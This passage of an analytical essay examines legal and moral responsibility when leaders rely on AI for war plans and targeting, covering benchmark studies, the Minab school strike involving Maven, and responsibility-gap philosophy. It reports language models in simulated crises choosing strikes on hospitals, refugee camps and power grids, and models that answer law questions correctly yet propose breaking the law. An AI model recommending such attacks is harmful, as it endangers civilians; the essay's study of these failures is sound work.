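The assumption that nobody knows which strikes are wrong may also be false. Suppose a review of the first system's mistakes finds that 40 of every 50 involve targets whose data are more than two years old, and that 100 of the 1,000 targets have data that old. The error rate is 40% for those targets and about 1.1% for the other 900. A leader who has read the review and still approves the old targets unchecked is accepting a high risk of error on specific targets, rather than a general risk across the whole list. Additional Protocol I presumes that people, and places such as homes and schools, are civilian in case of doubt, and a 40% chance of error is plainly doubt. It may still fall short of knowledge under Article 30, but the leader can no longer say that there was no way to tell which targets to check.

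### What published tests could have told a user

Leaders can learn about some of language models' failings from open research. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In every run, one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose three actions per country from a menu of 30, which included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps.

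| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as electric power facilities, serve both civilian and military purposes. The three models differed markedly over plainly civilian targets but not significantly over dual-use ones, which they all struck often. A planning staff should therefore have expected a language model to suggest attacking a power grid. Drinkall assigned a power facility a notional ten deaths, based on three past incidents in a database of deaths directly caused by violence. Such an estimate would miss patients who die weeks later in a hospital without electricity.

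The simulation used off-the-shelf models and a fixed menu of options, so it cannot predict how a military product will behave. Models score better on newer tests, but those tests measure different things. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4% correct. But GPT-4o had chosen civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs, so a model that answers questions about the rules correctly may still propose breaking them.

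In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing planning by asking nine models for decisions in 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the tested situations, and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in between 31.0% and 38.5%, and one of them fell to 7.5% after it was compressed to save memory. The models broke the law mostly because they failed to notice that a legal limit applied. Three of the tested models, including the two best, also judged the answers, though they used checklists written by military lawyers. Each scenario covered a single engagement, because Li and colleagues deliberately left out the strategy of whole wars.

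GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 are long out of date. The leading models in *WARBENCH* were current when Li and colleagues tested them in early 2026, but newer ones have appeared since. The published results put a leader on notice that models differ and that somebody must test the exact version in use, including any compressed copy in the field. They do not show that a particular plan was unlawful. A prosecutor could use them to challenge the claim that nobody could have known of the problem, but would still need evidence of what the leader knew about the specific system.

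### Rejecting good advice

A leader can also err by overruling the machine. If a well-tested system warns that a building is a hospital and the commander bombs it on a hunch that it is a headquarters, the warning is strong evidence against a claim of honest mistake. The commander may have had better information, but will need to show it.

A commander who rejects an AI's recommendation to strike cannot be guilty of an unlawful attack, because the law of war forbids certain attacks but never requires one. A national military code might still punish the commander for a failure of duty.

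A choice between two ways of reaching the same end is harder to judge. Article 57 requires an attacker choosing among objectives that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose a system's casualty estimates have proved consistently better than the staff's, and it proposes a way to gain the same advantage with a third of the deaths. A commander who refuses to look at the proposal because "machines don't understand war" may be failing to take a feasible precaution. The case for saying so will become stronger as more armed forces acquire reliable systems. A criminal conviction would still require that the commander knew the chosen attack would cause clearly excessive harm, and wrongly disbelieving the machine would be treated like any other mistake of fact.

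An inquiry must first establish what the machine showed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of a crew rejecting correct output, but Crootof writes that the ship's system displayed the airliner with a fighter's icon and that the crew trusted the system too much. The disaster can support either lesson about relying on machines, depending on which part of the display one considers.

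### The minister's defence of Plan A

The minister has a fair case for preferring Plan A to Plan B as a whole, provided that somebody had tested the system's forecasts.

The blackout needs a separate defence, which is much weaker. The staff could not check the system's reasons for including it. A system trained on past wars probably cannot predict how a government will respond when a city loses power, because those wars offer few comparable cases. Above all, the legal adviser had identified the danger. The minister could have delayed the strikes on the grid for a day while someone checked the hospitals' generators, and nothing suggests that the delay would have seriously harmed the campaign.

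So the minister's reliance on the system was probably unreasonable with regard to the hospitals, and the approval probably breached Article 57. The ICC would probably still not find a war crime. If the minister honestly assumed that the hospitals would cope, Article 32 applies even though the assumption was careless. Under Hayashi's stricter test the minister would lose that defence, and a national court that accepts recklessness might convict.

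If the minister had ordered the strikes on the grid, the general could plead Article 33 for the first two weeks. The reports from week three weaken that plea. From then on, Article 57 also required whoever was directing the strikes to suspend them if the harm had become clearly out of proportion to the advantage.

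## A recent case: the strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. No public evidence suggests that a machine devised the war plan, so the case concerns targeting within a campaign rather than delegated strategy. It is still a good test of the legal steps, because the mistake passed through a decision-support system and two bodies have investigated it, although many of the facts remain secret.

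### How the missiles came to hit a school

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites satellite images that show a wall being built between the school and the base in 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

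YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the school building "was the intended point of impact". One missile struck the lower floor, and another then struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission called the interval brief, but a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts the two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The difference matters because attackers must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Somebody might have had time to check the result of the first strike if the interval was 40 minutes, but not if it was only moments.

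Counts of the dead vary. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state television still gave 168 in November. Kumar gave at least 175 in April, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gave at least 165. The lower totals are probably more reliable because they come from later and more detailed counts, but the legal questions are the same whichever figure is used. Many early reports also described the school as a girls' school, although boys studied there too.

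The fullest account of the error comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. They said some intelligence analysts had noticed that the site had changed. The newspaper also cites a Bloomberg report from June that one analyst spotted changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so staff had little time to finalise each one. Staff fed the old Minab entry into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

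Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and nobody can say whether one would have caught the mistake.

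The officials blamed an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. This explanation fits the satellite images, but it also spreads the blame so widely that no individual stands out as responsible, which may suit an institution investigating itself.

AI's contribution to the strike is uncertain. In March, Marta Bo wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause and that human error was the key factor. The officials' later account is compatible with this, because Maven can process a target without Claude, and people had left the false entry uncorrected for years. Staff who copied the same entry onto a paper list would have listed the school too. Maven probably mainly sped up the process and made some users think a check had taken place.

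One news report conflicts with the explanation that an entry was forgotten. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters dispatch carried by The Straits Times, reports that the UN mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody had studied the building recently, and it is much harder to explain how they failed to see that it was a school. Other accounts of the mission's report do not mention the commander, so this detail needs confirmation.

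### What Washington and Palantir have said

The New York Times reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible for the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026). Hegseth then announced a formal inquiry under a general from outside Central Command and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command and ordered the inquiry, told Congress in May that it was complex and incomplete. According to Shalev, Cooper also conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

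President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, officials were telling the Los Angeles Times that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry.

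A separate intelligence review has also stalled. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a CNN report, describes a three-phase damage assessment. The first two phases took a week and confirmed that US forces had hit the school. The Pentagon never authorised the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have examined why they hit it. A source told CNN that Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into it.

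Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The function has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The addition suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

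Publishing the inquiry's findings might not settle who was at fault. The inquiry is a 15-6 investigation, which establishes facts and makes recommendations. Kumar doubts that it will consider whether anyone committed a war crime. In December an Army investigation into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait recommended no discipline. An official said that finding misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*.

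### The UN finding of recklessness

The UN mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protesters, published its findings on 17 September. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission wrote that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*. In the mission's view, the United States struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

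The missile hit exactly where its users aimed it, but in the law of war "indiscriminate" also covers an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective. The mission's complaint is that nobody had established that the building was a military objective.

The Pentagon declined to comment. A White House spokeswoman said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Neither disputed a particular fact in the report.

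Some lawyers who are not defending the administration also find the UN mission's reasoning thin. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the international lawyer Gabor Rona calls the mission's case against Iran's government convincing, but thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case against the United States. In Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a critic is not persuaded by the mission's analysis, despite considering the whole war a crime of aggression and having no doubt that American forces committed war crimes in it.

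One weakness is that the mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the United States", while a criminal court must find that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but the officers who approved the strike may not have known. Their combined knowledge may be enough to hold a state responsible, but not to convict an individual, as Judge Hebert recognised in the Farben case. A prosecutor could argue instead that the officers knew that many entries were years old and that nobody had rechecked them. That knowledge would amount to awareness of a substantial risk, even if the officers had no suspicion about this building, but the public evidence does not yet establish that they had it.

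Bo goes further than the mission, arguing that the failure was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on Lawfire, a law blog hosted by Duke University, disagrees. The building had been a command headquarters, and its wall could have looked like blast protection. Guard members dropping off their children could have looked like officers going to work. The post notes that the Pentagon's manual requires diligence and good faith, not perfection.

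These are good explanations of how somebody who studied the building could have mistaken it, but nothing in the officials' account suggests that anybody at Central Command did study it. If nobody did, most of the explanations are irrelevant. The lack of any sign that somebody studied the building also weakens Bo's argument, because people who never looked may never have become aware of the risk. The post also raises the possibility that Iran was using the pupils as shields. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school, and even if Iran had been using the pupils as shields, the attackers would still have had a duty to verify the target.

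The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would require. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor would have to charge an intentional attack on civilians or on a school, or a clearly excessive attack. Recklessness is generally not enough for those charges. Kumar explains that American military law is no easier to use, because it defines no specific war crimes and "willfully" is generally taken to mean deliberately.

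Iran has nevertheless begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, and is considering going to the ICC, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). State immunity will probably be an obstacle to claims against the American government itself. Iran is not a member of the ICC but could declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction. That might expose Iran's own officials to prosecution, since the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity.

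### From the analyst to the President

The analyst who logged the remark in 2019 had noticed the problem and has the least to answer for. The people who maintained the main database are more open to blame. If it was somebody's job to keep the entry current, neglecting it could be dereliction of duty, but it is very unlikely to be a war crime. An inquiry would need to establish who was responsible for the entry, when anyone last reviewed it, and whether anybody read the analyst's remark.

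The targeting staff were best placed to verify the target, and discipline is the most likely consequence for them. Their trust in Maven helps them against a charge of recklessness, because a person who honestly believes software has checked the data is not aware of the risk. It is a weak defense against a charge of carelessness if nobody had told them the software did this. The missing evidence includes the target file, the dates on their screens, how long they spent on the target and what training they had received.

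Cooper could face professional consequences for a badly run process even if he knew nothing about the school. Criminal command responsibility would require a crime by one of his subordinates, and no public evidence yet proves one. Investigators would have to establish who approved the final list and whether Cooper knew that the civilian-harm team had not seen it. If there was a crime, blocking the intelligence review, as CNN's source alleges, could also count as a failure to have it punished. However, Cooper himself ordered the inquiry, which is led by an outside general.

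Hegseth is connected to the strike mainly through his policies. He cut the teams, replaced senior military lawyers and spoke of "stupid rules of engagement", which the mission treated as signs that protecting civilians had become a lower priority. He had some warning, because retired military leaders had voiced concern about the planned cuts in July 2025. This is a strong basis for political and moral responsibility, and he has already faced an impeachment vote. To prove criminal liability, a prosecutor would need evidence that he knew of a crime or of a specific danger to civilians, for example from a briefing that the first day's list contained unverified sites, but no such evidence is public.

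The President answers politically for the decision to go to war and for the scale of the opening assault. If the war was an act of aggression, that responsibility doesn't depend on how the school came to be on the target list. Responsibility for the strike itself is unresolved, because it isn't known who set the pace of the assault or whether anyone told the White House how that pace would affect checks on targets.

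Palantir's responsibility is mainly contractual, and even that is limited, because military contractors are indemnified from product liability, as Crootof points out. Nothing suggests that the company had the purpose of helping anyone commit a crime. What Maven could do in February is disputed. Bo writes that such platforms include functions to flag the age of data, which would mean that the users failed to configure Maven properly. The Los Angeles Times reports only that Palantir added its new checks afterwards. The contract, the software's settings and the manuals would show which account is right. Former senior military officials who now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances inside Central Command's headquarters, might also be able to say, if they knew what Central Command's staff expected of the software.

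### Sanctions after earlier mistakes

The United States has punished few people for comparable mistakes.

| Incident | Deaths | Mistake | Official description | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | The crew took an airliner for a fighter | "A tragic and regrettable accident" | None |
| Kunduz, 2015 | At least 42 | An aircrew took a hospital for a building held by the Taliban | "Tragic incident" | Discipline for 16 people, no criminal charges |
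| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Drone operators took an aid worker's car for a bomber's | "Tragic mistake" | None |

After the Vincennes disaster, the investigating admiral recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defence secretary declined to issue it. The ship's captain later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon blamed a breakdown in procedure rather than negligence, and disciplined nobody.

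Kunduz led to the heaviest sanctions, but Kumar calls even these minimal. They were removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. The military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It said this was not a war crime, because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the aircraft took off before its crew obtained the list. As in Minab, information that would have saved lives existed but did not reach the people who fired.

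The sanctions depended on whether identifiable people were found to have broken rules that applied to them, not on the number of dead, since the Vincennes killed by far the most people. Officials describe many small failures at Minab and no decisive one, which is closer to the Pentagon's explanation of Kabul. If the inquiry adopts that account, individual discipline is unlikely unless it also identifies somebody who knew how old the entry was or skipped a required check.

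## Whether it is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's strategy

If the ICC acquitted the minister who approved Plan A, the minister might still deserve blame. Criminal courts don't punish most carelessness, but people often blame each other for it, and reasonably so. Whether blame is fair depends on what a person must know and control to deserve it, and on whether a leader who adopts a machine's plan meets that standard.

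Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three parts of moral responsibility: deserving blame for a decision, being the person whose decision it really was, and being able to explain and justify it. All three usually apply to the same person, but not always. A manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. An official who relied on opaque software may be unable to justify the result but still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly.

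### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept roughly the same conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three: the person's actions helped to cause the outcome, the person was able to consider the likely consequences, and the person was free to act differently. The first and third amount to control, and the second to knowledge.

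The minister controlled whether Plan A went ahead, but had less control over what was in it. A minister can ask a general to drop the blackout and rework the rest, because the general knows what the blackout was for. If nobody knows why the system included the blackout, the staff can't tell whether the plan still works without it. Unless they run the system again with the hospitals' power protected, the minister has to accept or reject the whole plan.

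Knowledge is the harder condition to meet. The minister knew what Plan A would do to the city, but not why that should help end the war. If a human had written the plan, the minister could have asked for the reasoning and perhaps found a false assumption in it.

Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the familiar example of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a minister who cannot judge a plan in a 40-minute meeting may have had months to get the system tested. A fair judgement of the approval must therefore take into account what the minister did before the meeting.

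### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be blamed, though no person meets the conditions for blame. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and the argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
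2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be justly held responsible.
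5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep average waits as short as possible, but it still could not have predicted or prevented this one. Matthias thinks statistics don't help, because we can know that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly without knowing who is responsible when one fails. Similarly, the 70% attached to Plan A doesn't settle who is responsible if the plan fails.

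Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and in any case they could not predict what the machine would learn, so they are no more responsible for it than parents are for children who have left home. The commander's orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to be responsible.

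Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. On this view, killing people when nobody can be held responsible is treating them like vermin. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons because nobody can fairly answer for what they do.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the view that the machine is beyond blame. The dispute matters little for the minister's responsibility, because blaming an adviser does not clear the person who took the advice.

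Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains when people make the final decision but rely crucially on AI, like a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. A minister with a machine's plan is in a similar position, but much of the original argument no longer applies. The autonomous aircraft did something nobody had chosen, whereas Plan A was a document that included the blackout, and people carried it out. The third step of Matthias's argument may be true of how the system arrived at the plan, but not of the actions set out in the plan. The minister had difficulty judging whether the plan was any good, so the gap, if there is one, comes much more from a lack of knowledge than from a lack of control.

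The two sides in this debate often start from different ideas of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that some writers think facts about a person, such as control and knowledge, settle whether that person is responsible, while others think responsibility depends on our practices of blaming and resenting. Oimann and Tollon found no one in the second group who believed in the responsibility gap. This is unsurprising, because people who see responsibility as a practice can adapt the practice when a new kind of adviser appears.

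### Responsibility for using the machine

Some philosophers accept that blame requires control but think commanders have enough of it. A person who fires blindly into a crowd doesn't control who is hit, but does control whether anyone is in danger. A commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon likewise controls a risk, even without controlling the particular death. This argument is convincing about control, and it shows that the commander owes an explanation. It doesn't by itself show that the commander is to blame, because some risks are worth taking and some dangers nobody could have foreseen.

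Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they committed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent is negligent, just as it is negligent to give a learner the car keys and stay at home. The people who deploy a nearly autonomous machine are therefore still responsible.

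Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and a once-in-300-years flood may destroy it without anyone having done wrong. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its tolerance level. In their view, a weapon that selects its own targets must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. If public authorities, engineers and commanders have all met their obligations, a malfunction can kill a civilian without anyone being to blame, though someone may still owe compensation.

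The approach is sensible, but it needs numbers that are rarely available for strategy. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a malaria drug that causes hallucinations. Regulators have to count side effects across many patients, because one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is acceptable. A targeting system may produce thousands of results to count, but a government fights few wars, and no two are alike. Someone would also have to check the system's casualty forecasts independently before a leader could use them to show that the first condition was met.

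### A system that responds to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for people to have meaningful control of a system. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people concerned, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. They describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave right answers for the wrong reason and would have failed on a husky photographed in snow.

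A planning staff can test for tracking even if it cannot follow the system's reasoning. The staff can tell the system that the hospitals have no generators, or that sparing patients matters twice as much as before, and see whether the plan changes. If the blackout stays in the plan whatever the staff enters, the system is not responding to the need to spare patients.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to properly understand the system and its moral significance. That person need not be the minister. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a pilot must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that responsibility for a crash may lie with one of them. But before take-off the pilot must check, or have someone check, that the aircraft will let the pilot do what an emergency may require.

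A planning system that nobody understands is not under meaningful control, but someone can still be responsible for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to accept responsibility for the outcome. A minister who adopts a system's plan knowing that nobody can explain the system is at least as responsible.

### Whether the decision was the leader's own

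Zeiser has a different worry, which would remain even if the system never made a factual mistake. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants. She values diversity, team spirit and specialist skill, but cannot see how the software weighs experience against education. If she follows its ranking, her choice reflects values she never endorsed and is to that extent less her own. The choice would still be less her own if the software's values matched hers by luck, because she would not have based it on her values.

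A war plan contains many value judgements. To rank Plan A above Plan B, a system has to weigh a better chance of peace against the number of people killed, and perhaps deaths now against deaths next month. If the minister approves the plan without seeing those weights, the approval is poor evidence of what the minister thinks civilian lives are worth. Asking the system for forecasts instead of recommendations helps only partly, because developers also make value judgements when they choose what to measure and which data to use. Zeiser prefers systems whose values the user can understand and adjust, and thinks ownership comes in degrees.

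Leaders should not take much comfort from this. As Zeiser points out, the care people take over the facts behind a decision also reveals their character. A minister who accepts someone else's weighing of lives without asking what it was shows how little the question mattered to him or her, and the choice not to ask is entirely the minister's own.

### What is different about strategy

Matthias thinks people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or knows more than they do. Speed is the usual concern with weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that putting a person in the loop guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. But leaders normally have days or weeks to consider a strategy.

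Political leaders also have more choice than an operator. An operator works with whatever system the army supplies, but a government can decide which system to buy, what aims to set for it, whom to ask for a second opinion and whether to consult a machine at all. Most importantly, it can stop a campaign that has already begun. A missile usually cannot be recalled after launch, but during a campaign of several months leaders receive new evidence every week and can change course in response.

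These advantages make blame fairer, but leaders can lose them. Sparrow expects a faster pace of battle to push people out of decisions, since an army that waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. If both sides let machines revise their campaigns hourly, leaders will have much less time to think. A new minister may inherit a system that predecessors chose, and stopping halfway through an offensive may leave an army exposed.

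The remaining difficulty is the machine's superior knowledge. Even with a month to study the plan, a minister might not see why it should work.

### Reasons for the plan and reasons for trusting its source

A leader can defend a decision with reasons about the plan itself or reasons about its source. A reason of the first kind might be that the blackout will disable the enemy's air defences and that this is worth the harm. A reason of the second kind might be that the system's earlier forecasts proved accurate. The minister had almost no reasons of the first kind for the blackout, so it matters whether the second kind is enough.

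In ordinary life, an expert's advice is often a good reason to act. A patient has a good reason to take a drug her doctor prescribed, even if she knows no chemistry. A minister can adopt a general's plan without being able to check the artillery calculations. Zeiser accepts that nobody can avoid relying on other people's testimony and expertise.

However, doctors and generals are subject to safeguards that a planning system may lack. A doctor has passed examinations, can explain the prescription, and can lose the right to practise. Another doctor can examine the same patient and disagree. A minister can question a general, who will probably have to carry out the plan and live with the result. Testing can replace some of these safeguards. A minister can judge an untested system only by its output, but a well-tested one may deserve more trust than a confident general with a poor record.

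The patient also takes the risk on herself, so she owes nobody else an account of why she trusted her doctor. The minister risked other people's lives, and the patients in the city's hospitals had no say in the choice of adviser. The minister's trust in the system is therefore a weaker defence than the patient's trust in her doctor.

It is probably best to separate questions of fact from questions of value. To predict whether the enemy will agree to a ceasefire, a leader can reasonably rely on a source with a proven record of such predictions. But a record of accurate forecasts does not show that a system weighs lives as it should. A leader therefore needs his or her own reasons for accepting a number of deaths in return for a better chance of peace, even if the estimate of those deaths came from elsewhere. The legal adviser's warning also called for an answer about the plan itself.

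Filler sees the most pressing ethical danger of military AI as commanders using it as an excuse to give up responsibility for judgement. The two kinds of reasons help distinguish honest reliance from such an excuse, because a leader who honestly relied on a system can produce the evidence that made it trustworthy.

### A system far better than its users

The hardest case for this solution is a system so much better than its users that they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would be pointless, because nobody would need the software if an expert were available.

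Suppose a planning system picks the better of two plans 90% of the time. The leaders overrule it in one case out of five, but they cannot tell when it is wrong, so they are in effect overruling it at random. When they do, the other plan is the better one only 10% of the time. They therefore end up with the better plan 74% of the time (0.8 × 90% plus 0.2 × 10%), compared with 90% if they never overruled it. Requiring them to exercise real judgement would then lead to more deaths, but if they always defer, their approval is a formality.

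In such a case it would be unfair to blame a leader for one of the 10% of choices that the system gets wrong. The leader still has to answer for the policy of deferring to it, which means showing that the system really was right 90% of the time, that this rate applied to this kind of war, and that someone was watching for signs of failure. The excuse is hard to justify in strategy, because leaders who cannot judge the plans can judge the system only by its results, and wars produce few results, usually late. A leader who merely assumes that the system is superior does not have this excuse.

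Even if an AI system were far better at strategy than any person, leaders would still have something to judge. A minister who cannot tell whether a blackout will shorten the war can still see that the plan would cut power to a hospital, and can forbid it. Forbidding it may make the plan less effective, perhaps in ways that nobody can estimate, but a minister who accepts this to protect the patients has made a decision that he or she can explain.

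A small gap in responsibility remains, because a leader may check the evidence, set proper limits, keep watch and still adopt a plan that fails terribly for reasons no human could understand. It seems right to say that nobody is to blame for such a failure, but that the government still owes the victims an explanation and compensation.

### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A choice is tragic if moral obligations conflict so badly that the person choosing must sacrifice one and will have something to regret whatever they do. A doctor who has time to save only one of two dying patients faces such a choice.

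Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice, one that has no right answer. People can persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and bear the consequences. Self-deception rewards ignorance, delegation moves the distress to another person, and taking responsibility can crush people with guilt or expose them to unfair punishment. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one does less harm, but only if society does not then look for a human to blame. Danaher limits the argument to truly tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

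Danaher considers Di Nucci's objection that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. In Di Nucci's view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the underlying choice could not be, and that people should not be blamed for the outcomes of tragic choices. The second reply undermines the case for the machine, because if nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, a minister who makes it unaided is just as blameless, and the machine provides only relief from distress.

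Another objection is that leaders will call a choice tragic to hide behind the software. Danaher gives the example of Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after they helped advertisers target antisemites. Danaher would require open deliberation before any delegation, and suggests insurance funds to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. Governments can set up such funds, but they plan wars in secret, so the open deliberation would have to happen before a war and cover only general rules.

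Software can also make a tragic choice harder to avoid, because someone has to turn the trade-off into numbers. Danaher concedes this and suggests that a deliberately opaque system may sometimes be kinder. Using such a system for a war plan would be a serious mistake, because it would conceal the weights it assigned to the lives at stake.

The strongest reason to doubt that a machine should relieve leaders of the burden of ordering people's deaths is that the burden gives them a reason to hesitate, look for another way and stop early. Without it, they may show less restraint. Danaher compares delegation to two farmers asking an arbitrator to divide a field. Both farmers have agreed to the arbitrator, but the civilians who would be harmed by a leader's weaker restraint have not agreed to the delegation.

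### Many hands

When several people are each a little at fault for a harm, philosophers call it the problem of many hands. It is more common than a responsibility gap, in which nobody is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, because perhaps none of the failures would have been fatal on its own.

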